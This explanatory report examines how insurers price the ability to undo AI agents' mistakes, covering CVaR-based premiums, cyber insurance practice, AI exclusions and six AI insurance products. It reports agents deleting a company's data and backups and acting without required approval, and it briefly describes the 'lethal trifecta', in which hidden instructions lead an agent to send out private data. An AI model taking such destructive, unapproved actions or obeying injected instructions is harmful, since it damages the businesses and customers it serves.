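Here θ is the percentage loading, CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ is the charge for each dollar of that average. Xu and colleagues apply the formula to single tasks, but it also works for a year's claims.

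Suppose the retailer's errors occur independently at a steady average rate. Undo would reduce the insurer's average payment in the worst 5% of years by 57%, from about $353,000 to $153,000, but would reduce its expected payments by 72%. When large losses are rarer, the yearly total varies more relative to its average. For example, a year with four unreversed errors is far above the average of 1.4. If λ is 0.1, the charge for bad years falls from about $35,000 to $15,000 but rises from 20% to 31% of expected payments. The fair premium should therefore fall by a smaller percentage than the expected loss.

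The gap is much wider if undo can't reverse the worst loss. Suppose there is also a 1-in-50 chance each year that the agent sends the whole customer list to an outsider, at a cost of $2 million, and the policy's limit is high enough to cover it. Undo now reduces the average loss in the worst 5% of years by only 16%, from about $1.09 million to $0.91 million. The charge for bad years is still about $91,000, nearly twice what the insurer expects to pay for all the ordinary errors. With a limit of $100,000, the insurer would avoid most of this risk, but the retailer would bear $1.9 million if the disclosure happened.

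The ability to undo an action reduces the worst losses when those losses are reversible. If the $2 million loss came from deleting the main database, and a separate backup could cheaply reverse nine in ten such deletions, an unreversed deletion would become a 1-in-500 event. Its contribution to the CVaR would fall from about $800,000 to $80,000. For a firm such as PocketOS, whose data and backups disappeared together, a backup stored elsewhere might reduce the charge for bad years more than it reduced the average loss.

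Undo also may not replace insurance when some losses can't be reversed. *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2026) shows that self-insurance, such as undo, and market insurance can be complements when self-insurance has little effect on the likelihood of large losses and the loading is high. Ehrlich and Becker had assumed that an accident could cause only one size of loss, but agents can cause losses of many sizes. A retailer might sensibly use undo for overwritten records and buy insurance for the customer list.

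The fair premium also depends on how the insurer measures bad years. Value-at-Risk, a common alternative to CVaR, is the loss that a firm should exceed in no more than, say, 5% of years. At that level, a $2 million loss with a 2% yearly chance has, on its own, a Value-at-Risk of zero. Halving the loss to $1 million would halve the CVaR, from $800,000 to $400,000, but leave the Value-at-Risk unchanged. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) studies a firm that manages a single possible loss without insurance. If the firm uses Value-at-Risk, its best plan never needs to combine reducing the loss's probability with reducing its size. If it uses CVaR, which Chong calls Tail Value-at-Risk, the best plan sometimes combines them. An insurer that sets its capital by Value-at-Risk could similarly give too little credit to undo that shrinks rare, large losses.

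These calculations also assume that customers' recoveries don't fail from a shared cause. If they did, the charge for bad years would be higher.

### Where undo fits in a premium formula

Written out in full, the formula that Trout and colleagues sketch has room for most of these elements:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

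They would estimate severity from past incidents and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent fail as badly as possible. They would estimate probability from tests of how often the agent fails in expected conditions. Feature rating enters through the system specification. The accumulation loading is the charge for correlated claims.

For the retailer without undo, severity is the $35,000 the insurer pays per error, probability is 5 in 10,000, and exposure is 10,000 changes. If the other adjustments are set to 1 and the full 35% loading replaces the profit margin, the formula gives the same $269,000 as before.

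The insurer could account for undo by lowering severity, its average payment per error, from $35,000 to $9,800, or by applying a multiplier of 0.28 for the system specification. Either way, the premium comes to about $75,000. An insurer that made both adjustments would charge about $21,000 and lose money, since it expects to pay $49,000 in claims. This could easily happen if the insurer took its severity figures from businesses that already had good backups, because those figures would include the benefit of undo and a further discount would count it twice. Using past claims to estimate the probability of an error could cause the same problem, because errors that customers reversed cheaply would never appear among the claims.

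It makes sense for an insurer to account for recoverability through severity when it has measured how often recovery works and what it costs, and through the system specification when it knows only that a safeguard exists. As precedents, Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurers' discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, including robust backups, and differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance based on engineers' safety reports.

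The fair discount in the retailer's example is 72%, far above either precedent, but it depends on the insurer's confidence that undo can reach four in five errors and works on nine in ten of those. If undo worked on only half of the errors it could reach, the fair discount would be 40%. If it worked on about 31% of them, the fair discount would be 25%. An insurer that has seen a backup policy but no restore test could reasonably offer a discount closer to 25% or 40%.

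## Does cyber insurance already reward the ability to recover?

Insurers have sold cyber cover for about three decades, and it pays for many of the repairs that an agent's mistakes require. Its prices are therefore the nearest existing test of whether insurers charge less to customers who can recover. Cyber insurers mostly treat backups as a condition of offering cover. Discounts given only for the ability to recover, and based on measured savings, are much harder to find.

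### How a cyber policy pays for recovery

A cyber policy usually combines several kinds of cover. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* lists systems recovery, public relations, and responses to compromised data and extortion among the services that policies pay for. According to Trout and colleagues, the policyholder calls a 24-hour hotline after an attack, and the insurer activates a panel of pre-approved lawyers. The lawyers bring in forensic investigators and publicists at rates the insurer has already negotiated. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance-industry research body, describes an incident as a V, in which a company's output falls and then recovers, and credits insurers with helping customers to "shrink the V".

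Business interruption cover replaces income that a company loses while its systems are down. The insurer normally starts to pay only after a waiting period, which is set in hours. The cover also has a restoration period, which ends when the company has its systems working again or reasonably should have.

Suppose the retailer loses $1,000 of profit for every hour its shop is closed, and its policy has a 12-hour waiting period. If it restores its database in 10 hours, it absorbs the $10,000 loss itself and the insurer pays nothing. If the restoration takes 60 hours, the insurer pays for 48 of them, or $48,000. If the retailer has no backup and spends ten days rebuilding its records by hand, the insurer pays $228,000. The waiting period works like a deductible measured in hours, so restoring from backup within 12 hours eliminates this part of the claim.

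Backups affect the other parts of a policy unevenly.

| Cover | What it pays for | Effect of a working backup |
|---|---|---|
| Data restoration | Recovering or recreating files | Large saving, because copying files back is cheaper than recreating them |
| Business interruption | Income lost after the waiting period | Large saving if the restoration is fast |
| Extortion | Negotiators and, where the law allows, the ransom | Large saving if the attacker has only locked the files |
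| Incident response | Lawyers, investigators and notices to customers | Small saving, because someone still has to find out what the attacker did |
| Liability | Claims by customers and regulators | Little or none if the attacker has copied personal data |

### What underwriters ask

Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues studied 235 filings that insurers had made with US state regulators (*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, 2019). The application forms in these filings contained 118 different questions, with a median of 26 per form. Some were about backup procedures, and several were about whether the applicant had a disaster recovery plan. Many needed only a yes or no, such as "Do you utilize firewall and intrusion prevention measures for your network and computer systems?" Only one form had a question about how the applicant divided its security budget between preventing, detecting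 and responding to incidents.

A retailer that practised a restore last month and one whose nightly backup has been failing since March could both answer yes if an insurer asked only whether they have backups. Insurers became more demanding after ransomware attacks increased in 2019. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a study by the large insurance broker Marsh McLennan, lists "secured, encrypted, and tested backups" among 12 controls that insurers now treat as a minimum. A company that lacked any of the 12 ran a higher risk of being refused cover. An insurer with doubts can also offer cover with a sublimit, a lower cap on one kind of loss, such as ransomware.

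A minimum requirement gives companies a strong reason to have a tested backup but no reason to improve on it, since a company that can restore in two hours passes the same test as one that needs two days. Insurers may also relax the requirement when they are competing hard for customers. Trout and colleagues argue that such competition makes it harder for underwriters to insist on good risk management, and that imposing minimum requirements earlier might have reduced the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021.

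Insurers have mostly relied on what applicants tell them, which can be wrong. Panda, Woods and colleagues (2019), in *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*, interviewed nine underwriters in the UK. Eight used self-reported application forms and seven telephoned applicants, but only three used external audits and one visited the site. Woods (2019), in *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer*, found that how much of a form covered an area of security didn't always match how important underwriters considered it.

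Since then, insurers have made more use of automated scans, which examine an applicant's systems from the internet within minutes. A scan can find an exposed login page or an out-of-date server, but not an offline backup, which can't be reached from the internet. Insurers therefore learn much more about prevention than about recovery from scans. Trout and colleagues report that insurers have also formed partnerships with cloud providers, which already hold much of the information about how customers have set up their systems. These partnerships could help insurers check whether customers have backups. Railway, for example, could have told an insurer that denseflux had none.

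### Where the 25% discount comes from

Trout and colleagues cite three sources for discounts of up to 25% for security that includes robust backups. The 25% figure appears in the work of Panda and colleagues, who collected 26 pricing schemes from filings in California and chose one that explicitly offered a discount for firewalls. Under that scheme, an information company with $40 million in revenue would pay $3,630 for $1 million of data-breach cover, less a discount of up to 25%, or about $900. The underwriter decided the size of the discount.

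Even for firewalls, the discount looks small compared with the benefit. Panda and colleagues assume a 1.5% chance of a breach each year, a loss of $170,000 and a firewall that prevents 80% of breaches. The firewall would then save about $2,040 a year in expected losses, more than twice the largest discount. The firewall costs $2,960, so the discount would cover less than a third of it. The average saving is probably larger than $2,040, because the $170,000 is a median and a few breaches cost far more than the rest.

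Romanosky and colleagues, the second source, found 69 price schedules in the filings. Of these, 39 used questions about the applicant's security, 11 adjusted the price only for ordinary factors such as industry and claims history, and 19 charged a flat rate, sometimes with a broad hazard category. Insurers had to explain their prices to regulators, and several said they had looked at what competitors charged. One had received no claims in three years, and another took its loss trends from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage money for others. Insurers had few claims to measure the security adjustments against, so they relied largely on underwriters' judgement.

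The third source describes a discount from Coalition, a cyber insurance provider, for customers that use its managed detection and response service, in which specialists watch a company's computers for intruders. Business Insurance's *Coalition to offer premium credits for cyber control use* (2024) puts the discount at up to 12.5%. Other providers advertise similar discounts. Cowbell takes 12% or 8% off for British customers that use certain Sophos detection tools, according to Patel's *Facilitating Access to Coverage for Sophos Customers in the UK*. The Royal Gazette's *Mosaic, Safe Security launch pioneering cyber incentive* reports that Mosaic offered up to 30% off to clients that shared a measured assessment of their security.

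None of these offers prices backups separately. In a submission to the Australian government, Coalition said that businesses with reliable backups, multifactor authentication and staff training typically pay lower premiums. That statement groups backups with two measures that mainly keep attackers out. The 25% is best read as the most that one insurer would take off for good security, so it is weak support for a discount of that size for an undo system.

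Insurers may also have less to gain from backups than their customers do. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach. The company bears the rest, so it has good reason to keep backups even if its insurer doesn't reward them.

### Do backups reduce claims?

Marsh McLennan's study comes closest to measuring the value of each security control. It matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with its records of US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. Companies that said they didn't use software to enforce secure settings across their systems were 5.58 times as likely to have a claim, or an incident that might lead to one, as companies that said they did. This was the highest ratio for any control. The next highest was 2.92, for managing administrator rights on individual computers.

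The analysts calculated no ratio for backups because they tested only controls that they expected to make successful attacks less frequent, and backups mainly reduce the loss from an attack. The study shows that an insurer can compare controls with claims, but it does not measure the effect of backups, the control that matters most here.

The ratios also need careful interpretation. About 96% of companies already enforced secure settings, so the 5.58 ratio for that control depends on the few that didn't. The analysts looked at each control separately, although companies with one often have others. Requiring multifactor authentication for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, meaning that companies with this protection had slightly more claims than those without it. Companies that also required it for remote logins and their most sensitive systems did better, with a combined ratio of 1.44.

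Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports a later finding with the same difficulty: companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. Rehearsals don't prevent break-ins directly, but they may help staff stop an intrusion before it becomes serious. It may also be that careful companies are more likely to hold rehearsals. Marsh itself mentions better security habits as a secondary benefit of planning. An insurer would face the same doubt about the cause if companies with good backups had fewer or smaller claims.

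Incidents are also too rare for a small insurer to learn much from its own customers. Woods cites an earlier finding that fewer than 0.3% of companies in most industries had an incident each year. At that rate, a randomised trial would need more than 8,600 companies to detect the effect of a product that halved the number of attacks. To measure how much backups save, an insurer has to compare the costs of companies that have already been attacked, and an insurer with 100,000 customers would see only about 300 such cases a year.

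Claims data from Coalition, which has more than 100,000 policyholders, are consistent with a benefit from backups. In 2025 the average initial ransom demand rose by 47% to over $1 million, yet 86% of the businesses attacked refused to pay. Coalition (2026) said this suggested that organisations had better backups and response plans. At Cowbell, average ransom payments fell by about 44% between 2022 and 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Cowbell's director of claims, Stephanie Hewerdine, partly credited backups that let customers recover without buying a decryption key, but the company also credited better negotiation and claims handling.

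Neither figure compares customers that had working backups with customers that didn't. Refusing to pay a ransom also doesn't make recovery cheap. Atlanta refused, and its recovery was still expensive. It would be more useful to compare total costs among companies of similar size that suffered similar attacks, grouped by the result of their last restore test. Insurers have the claims data to do this, but they would need to record the test results when they sell the policy.

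### Stolen files

Many ransomware gangs now copy a company's files before encrypting them, then threaten to publish the copies. A backup can restore the encrypted files but can't prevent publication. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports that attacks combining theft and encryption made up 70% of its ransomware claims in 2025. They cost $302,000 on average, twice as much as attacks that only encrypted files. If the remaining 30% were all encryption-only attacks, the combined attacks accounted for about 82% of the total cost of ransomware claims.

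The extra cost comes from legal liability and from the slow work of finding out whose data the attackers took. Unless a company can show from its logs that no data left, as in the European Data Protection Board's example, it still has to do that work even after a perfect restoration.

Backups also don't help with the most common claims, because restoring a company's files doesn't bring back stolen money. Business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a work email account, and funds-transfer fraud together made up 58% of all claims in Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026).

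### Why some insurers pay out much less than others

Trout and colleagues argue more broadly that insurers can reduce losses. Using US regulators' data from 2018 to 2024, they compared the loss ratios of the 20 largest cyber insurance groups. The loss ratio is the share of premiums paid out in claims, here including legal defence costs. The quarter of groups with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%. As ransomware spread, the gap between the best and worst quarters of the groups widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, then narrowed after insurers raised their prices. Trout and colleagues attribute part of the difference to insurers choosing customers carefully, requiring security controls and advising on how to prevent losses.

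Part of the gap would exist even if all the insurers were equally good, because ranking by results puts the lucky ones at the top. Suppose 20 identical insurers each collect $10 million in premiums a year and expect five claims of $1 million, for an expected loss ratio of 50%. In a typical year, the best five would average about 23% and the worst five about 78% by chance alone, a gap of 55 points. If each insurer instead expected 20 claims of $250,000, the gap would be about 27 points. The largest groups have many more claims than this, so luck probably explains much less of their gap, though a few very large claims can still largely determine an insurer's result for the year.

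An insurer can also halve its loss ratio by charging twice as much for the same risk, without preventing any losses. Trout and colleagues reply that accurate pricing alone can't explain such large differences, which is plausible, but that still leaves two explanations. An insurer that turned away companies without backups in 2019 would have paid fewer ransomware claims in 2020, and so would one that persuaded its existing customers to install backups. But the companies turned away by the first insurer would have been no better prepared than before, and some would presumably have bought cover elsewhere.

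The loss ratios don't show which of these happened. Some evidence suggests that selection alone can have a sizeable effect. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that better selection could cut 16% from cyber insurers' loss ratios. They also cite a survey of German businesses, reported by the insurer Allianz, in which losses to insured companies rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. But companies that buy insurance may already be more careful, and they may have improved their security for reasons unrelated to insurance. A better test would follow the same companies before and after their insurer began to demand tested backups.

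Many researchers doubt that cyber insurers have improved security much. In a 2025 University of California Press book based on interviews, observation and insurers' documents, the legal scholar Shauhin Talesh concludes that insurers have in effect become regulators but have failed to curb breaches. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this scepticism and say one reason for it is that insurance against crime can encourage criminals, who may expect an insured victim to pay.

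Selection and prevention both reduce claims, so an insurer deciding whether to ask about recovery has little reason to care which one produces the benefit. The difference matters to anyone who hopes premiums will lead developers to build agents with better undo, because selection could make asking about recovery profitable without changing any agents.

### What carries over to agents

Cyber policies were designed around intrusions. An article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a policy that defines a computer attack partly as an "unauthorized person gaining access to the computer system". The retailer's agent is not a person, and the retailer gave it access. Zhu (2026) points out in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that agents can cause large losses through flawed reasoning or unsafe delegation, without a break-in. Whether a cyber policy pays then depends on its wording,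 which insurers are starting to revise. Adam Tyra of the insurer At-Bay was more relaxed, telling Hurley in *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks*, "The fact that you had a loss is what's important to insurance coverage".

Much of the evidence about security controls is of little use in assessing such losses. Multifactor authentication keeps out unauthorized users, but it doesn't stop an agent with valid access from overwriting the wrong record. Zhu suggests that underwriters ask instead what authority the agent has, who must approve its actions and which systems it can change.

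The questions about backups apply better to agents. Ransomware gangs often try to destroy a company's backups before locking its files, so insurers want a copy that the gang can't reach. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's backups by accident. An underwriter could therefore ask whether the agent can reach any password or access token that would let it delete the backups. Keeping a copy offline helps protect it from both agents and attackers.

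Business interruption cover is a poorer fit. Ransomware attackers make themselves known and the shop closes, but Trout and colleagues note that agents often fail silently and keep producing plausible but wrong results. If the retailer's agent records a customer's address incorrectly, the shop stays open, the waiting period never starts, and the cost of repair grows with every order. A policy for agents would need to pay for finding and correcting bad records while the business keeps running.

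Insurers may learn more about actions that nobody can undo from fraud claims than from ransomware claims. Social engineering, in which a criminal deceives somebody into helping, was the direct cause of 71% of Coalition's funds-transfer fraud claims. An employee who pays a false invoice usually has the authority to make the payment, and getting the money back depends on a bank acting in time. An agent that pays the wrong supplier creates much the same problem. Insurers already have claims data on how often companies recover payments lost to fraud and how quickly they have to report them.

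The objection that insurance attracts criminals also doesn't apply to an agent's own mistakes. An agent won't confuse two surnames more often because the retailer is insured. Attackers who trick agents with hidden instructions might still prefer insured targets, though, and the retailer may take less care, as any policyholder might.

So far, cyber insurers' advice about agents leans towards prevention. Michael Phillips, who heads cyber underwriting at Coalition, gave Hurley a list of ten controls for reducing AI risk. The list includes human oversight, access management, monitoring, and incident response with business continuity, but it doesn't mention backups or rollback by name.

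## What do insurance products for AI agents cover, and do they price recovery?

At the end of 2026, a business's older insurance policies may exclude losses caused by an AI agent's mistake, or never mention AI. Insurers have begun to sell policies written for AI, and a few of these pay for repairs as well as lawsuits. Only one of six prominent products, from the cyber insurer Cowbell, has a published rating factor that mentions reversing an agent's actions. Cowbell hasn't published how much that factor changes the price.

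### Silence and exclusion in older policies

Cover for AI losses under a policy that never mentions AI is called silent coverage. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks after the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, when they found they might have to pay for cyber losses under policies written without cyberattacks in mind. The insurance market Lloyd's of London responded by requiring property policies to include or exclude cyber losses expressly by 2020 (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, 2026). The law firm Fenwick sees AI following a similar path, with insurers adding exclusions more often than express cover.

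The most widely available exclusions come from Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms for US insurers. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add three exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which cover harm to other people. According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text. This definition would include most agents built on language models. The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which can include privacy violations.

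This exclusion matters more to the retailer for the misdirected email than for the overwritten record. A general liability policy wouldn't normally pay to restore the record, because that is the retailer's own expense. But if the customer sues over the disclosed address, the exclusion may remove cover the retailer would otherwise have had.

W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". It could apply even to an email that an employee sent and AI only helped write. Leung and colleagues also list AIG among the insurers that have filed AI exclusions, though the full text of such filings isn't always public.

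It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. Klaimee, a start-up that insures agents, says on its Y Combinator page that ISO is making them the default, but ISO's forms are optional. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, told Big “I” that he expected 95% of insurers to adopt them immediately. Both companies sell cover to businesses that lose it elsewhere.

MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policies, but cyber insurers are generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story published in Claims Journal. QBE said its cyber policies would still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover.

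The retailer's errors didn't involve a conventional cyber incident. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the chief executive of the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases have "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use". When an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat it as a non-cyber event, and executives said parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for such decisions. The retailer could therefore have a good record of backups and a cyber policy that pays for data restoration, but no cover for the agent's mistake.

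### A map of what insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material up to May 2026. Three people independently judged whether each product covered a threat expressly, excluded it, left the matter unclear or took no public position. The results fall into four tiers:

| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| Expressly insured | An agent discloses sensitive information |
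| Silent | Employees use AI tools that their company hasn't approved |
| Actively excluded | Many uses of AI under W. R. Berkley's exclusion for professional and directors' liability |
| Outside conventional private insurance | One AI supplier's failure causes losses at many companies at once |

Of the 461 combinations in which a product took any position, 53% were express cover, 28% were silent and 20% were exclusions. These figures probably make the market look more generous than it is. If a product page named a threat such as "hallucination", the researchers counted that threat as covered without seeing the contract, and they describe the result as an upper bound. Their count also gives a start-up's policy the same weight as a Verisk form that any US insurer can adopt. They recorded that form as excluding only three threats, although they expect it to exclude more in practice.

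The map sorts losses by cause. Overwriting a backed-up record and overwriting the only copy could therefore fall under the same threat, even though the second would cost much more. Leung and colleagues use six tests of whether a risk is insurable, including whether insurers can assess its likely size and whether the largest possible loss has a limit. Being able to undo an agent's actions could help a risk pass both of these tests, but the map doesn't measure it.

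Leung and colleagues come closest to the subject when they discuss the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. An attacker can hide instructions in the content that make the agent send out the data. They say that current products don't appear to price this combination directly, and that underwriters should consider it when selecting customers. The retailer's agent has all three abilities if it reads incoming emails. Removing its ability to send email unsupervised would block this route of attack and prevent most misdirected messages, so an insurer that asked about one risk would also learn about the other.

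### Six products

The six products differ in which mistakes they cover and in whether they pay for the policyholder's own repairs.

| Product | What triggers cover | Highest stated limit | Who is covered | Own repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs (February 2026) | Harm caused by a voice agent | $50 million for AIUC's policies generally | The vendor; AIUC's policies can also cover its customers | Not stated |
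| Armilla AI Liability (April 2025) | Liability for AI errors, such as false output | $25 million | Businesses facing AI liability claims | Not stated |
| HSB AI Liability (March 2026) | Lawsuits over injury, property damage or advertising injury | Not stated | Small and medium-sized businesses | No |
| Cowbell Prime One (April 2026) | Unauthorised access to an AI system, or its misuse or manipulation | $10 million | Companies with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Data restoration, with conditions |
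| Cowbell AI Liability (on sale from January 2027) | An "AI Incident", which can be the agent's own error | Not stated | Small and medium-sized businesses using agents | Correcting output; money not recovered |
| Harbor (October 2026) | Risk left after Harbor's own monitoring and blocking | Not stated | Companies running agents | Not stated |

ElevenLabs, which makes software for voice agents, was the first company to have a policy in effect based on AIUC's certification standard. ElevenLabs says its agents qualified by going through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, covering security, safety, reliability, data privacy and accountability. Its example of an insured mistake is an agent giving a customer incorrect information. A voice agent can't take back what it has said, so recovery would mean calling the customer with a correction before they act on the mistake. ElevenLabs doesn't mention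 any requirement to be able to do this.

AIUC gave $50 million as the limit for its policies when it launched, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. ElevenLabs hasn't said how much cover it bought. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's policies would cover both vendors and their customers, so a vendor's policy might pay for some of the retailer's losses.

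Leung and colleagues describe Armilla's product as a liability policy with express AI triggers, backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital. It covers 30 of the 55 threats they consider, while AIUC's product covers 44. These counts measure how many kinds of causes each insurer says it covers, but a policy that covers many could still pay nothing towards restoring a database.

HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, designed its product to fill gaps left by exclusions in general liability policies. In one of its examples, an appliance shop's employee uses a chatbot to write dishwasher installation instructions, and the resulting leak damages a customer's home. The product also covers privacy lawsuits, so it might pay if the retailer's customer sued over the email. It wouldn't pay to restore the retailer's own records. Partner insurers add the cover to their own policies once regulators approve,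 so businesses can't buy it directly from HSB.

Prime One looks better suited to data losses, but its AI cover focuses on interference with AI systems. Cowbell's *Prime One* brochure describes an AI incident as "unauthorized access, misuse, or manipulation leading to data exposure or system compromise". An agent that overwrites the wrong record without anyone interfering doesn't clearly fit that description, though other parts of the policy might apply. The retailer may also be too small to buy Prime One. Cowbell sells smaller companies a policy called Prime 250, and its comparison of the two shows express AI cover only in Prime One.

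Cowbell's newest policy deals with the agent's own mistakes. Its definition of an AI incident now includes cases where an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate output, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Both of the retailer's errors could qualify. The insurer may pay to investigate and contain the incident, correct or withdraw the output, and notify the people who received it. It may also pay the usage charges that build up when an agent gets stuck in a loop. The policy can also cover legal claims and regulatory proceedings, although the published examples of claims don't include a breach of privacy.

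Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad calls before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Blocking a bad call prevents the loss, so Harbor has a direct reason to stop irreversible actions. It would have a reason to make actions easier to undo only if its guarantee also paid for harm that a customer could have reversed.

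### Paying for recovery and paying for its failure

The data restoration cover in Cowbell's Prime One policy pays to replace, restore, recreate or recover damaged data. If none of these is possible, Cowbell pays only the cost of establishing that. The policy can therefore pay less for data that is permanently lost than for data that can be restored.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two large retailers lose their order records in an event that the policy covers. The first can rebuild the records from partial copies for $60,000, and Cowbell pays that amount less the deductible. The second has no copies, and a specialist charges $8,000 to confirm that the data is gone. The second retailer is harmed more but has the smaller restoration claim. Cowbell could still pay it more overall, because the retailer may claim more for income lost during the interruption. But the restoration coverage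 gives Cowbell little reason to charge extra for data that nobody can recover.

It is also unclear whether this cover would apply to an agent's mistake. Cowbell's product page limits it to data compromised as a direct result of a "network security incident". The brochure describes it as covering recovery after a cyber incident or a system failure, which it defines as an unintentional problem that a security event didn't cause. Records that an agent overwrote by mistake might fit the brochure's description but not the product page's. Only the issued policy determines the cover, according to the brochure.

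Cowbell's new AI policy covers "unrecovered funds", the part of a mistaken payment that the business can't get back. In one of Cowbell's examples, reported in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), an agent that pays suppliers misreads their approval status and pays some of them twice. One supplier later goes into liquidation, and part of the money may be lost.

If the duplicate payment was $50,000 and the supplier returned $30,000 before it failed, the claim would be for $20,000, less any deductible. If the business noticed the same day and the supplier returned everything, there would be no claim for lost funds. Cowbell therefore pays less when customers notice mistaken payments quickly and can recover the money, which gives it a financial reason to ask how soon a customer reconciles its accounts, or whether its agent's payments wait overnight before they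 leave the bank.

### What affects the price

Cowbell rates customers with scores it calls Cowbell Factors, and has added three for AI to the existing eight. The first measures how well a company can see what its AI systems are doing and how much those systems can affect. It also covers human oversight, including "whether outputs can be reviewed, interrupted, or reversed". The second measures the systems' reliability and resistance to attack, and the third covers governance, such as access controls and testing.

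"Reversal" could mean having the authority to overturn an agent's decision or being able to restore what the agent changed. A manager may have the authority to overturn an agent's refusal of a refund even if no one can restore the customer record the agent overwrote. Cowbell lists reversal under human oversight, so it may be asking mainly about authority. To learn about restoration, an insurer would also have to ask whether an earlier copy exists and how long it lasts.

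Cowbell also hasn't published the weights of its eleven AI factors. If they counted equally and human oversight made up a quarter of the first, oversight would account for about 2% of the total score, and reversal for less. The real weights could be much higher. Bacudo reports that underwriters use the factors alongside other information, and Cowbell's *AI and Insurance* says the factors will change how AI risk is "evaluated, priced, and managed". A retailer that installed better undo might therefore pay a lower premium, but it couldn't calculate the saving beforehand to compare it with the cost of installation.

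Cowbell's Prime One customers may get a $25,000 reduction in their retention, which works like a deductible, for certain kinds of cover if they subscribe to the company's managed detection and response service (Cowbell, 2026). An insurer could reward a tested undo system in the same way. The reduction would help the customer only when undo failed and the loss was large enough to produce a claim, so its value would depend on how often that happened.

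The announcements, product pages and brochures for the six products list no discount, surcharge, deductible, limit or condition of cover tied to recoverability. AIUC's prices are supposed to reflect how safe a system is, and its customers have to pass its certification, but neither AIUC nor ElevenLabs publishes a separate price for the ability to undo an agent's actions.

Researchers can't easily look up the missing prices in regulators' records. Both Cowbell products are non-admitted, meaning the insurer isn't licensed in the customer's state and generally doesn't have to file its rates there. Romanosky and colleagues could study cyber insurance prices because insurers had filed them with state regulators. HSB's product needs regulators' approval, so its rates may become easier to find, but the product doesn't cover restoration.

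Public application forms include more about recovery, although they are for cyber insurance. In its Prime 250 renewal form (2022), Cowbell asks how often a company backs up critical data and whether the backups are encrypted, tested or kept separately. Tokio Marine HCC (2025) also asks how long the applicant would need to restore essential functions from backups after a widespread malware attack, which is more useful to know than a yes or no. For an agent, the insurer would also need to know how long it takes to correct a week of scattered errors without losing that week's genuine orders.

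Customers can already choose how long an outage must last before cover starts, and the effect of that choice depends on how fast they recover. Cowbell's comparison of Prime One and Prime 250 lists waiting periods from 6 to 48 hours. Suppose two companies each lose $1,000 an hour during an outage, and one needs 10 hours to recover while the other needs 60. Choosing a 24-hour wait instead of a 6-hour one would reduce the first company's cover by $4,000 per outage and the second's by $18,000. If the longer wait comes with a lower premium, as it normally would, the faster company has more reason to choose it. The insurer would then charge less for fast recovery without inspecting anyone's backups, but only for errors that stop the business.

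### Questions that underwriters could ask

Trout and colleagues propose a much longer set of questions for companies that want to insure agents. An underwriter would ask whether the agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and whether it works with other agents. The underwriter would also ask who is responsible for AI risk and whether that person can explain the main safeguards. The applicant would supply evidence of access controls, limits on how fast the agent can act, fallback procedures, incident plans and how often people override the agent.

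Insurers follow these recommendations only in part. Cowbell's factors include autonomy, oversight and access, and AIUC, where Trout works, tests agents before it insures them. Testudo, by contrast, promised before its launch that its policy would not involve "invasive, time-consuming audits". Avoiding such audits makes cover easier to buy but leaves the insurer more dependent on what applicants say about their systems.

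The list includes "roll-back evidence", but puts it beside version control under deployment and change management. In software, rolling back usually means returning a program to an earlier version after a bad update. Suppose the retailer's vendor releases an update on Tuesday that makes the agent mix up customers more often. On Wednesday, the vendor restores the old version and the new errors stop, but the records that the agent overwrote on Tuesday are still wrong. An underwriter who accepted this rollback as evidence of recoverability would give a discount for limiting the number of errors, even though the retailer still had to repair each one.

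Trout and colleagues suggest that responders to an incident may need to isolate an agent or return it to a safe state. Either step can stop further harm without repairing the harm already done. An underwriter would need to ask separately about the agent's completed actions, such as which ones the customer can reverse, for how long, and whether anyone has practised reversing them with live data.

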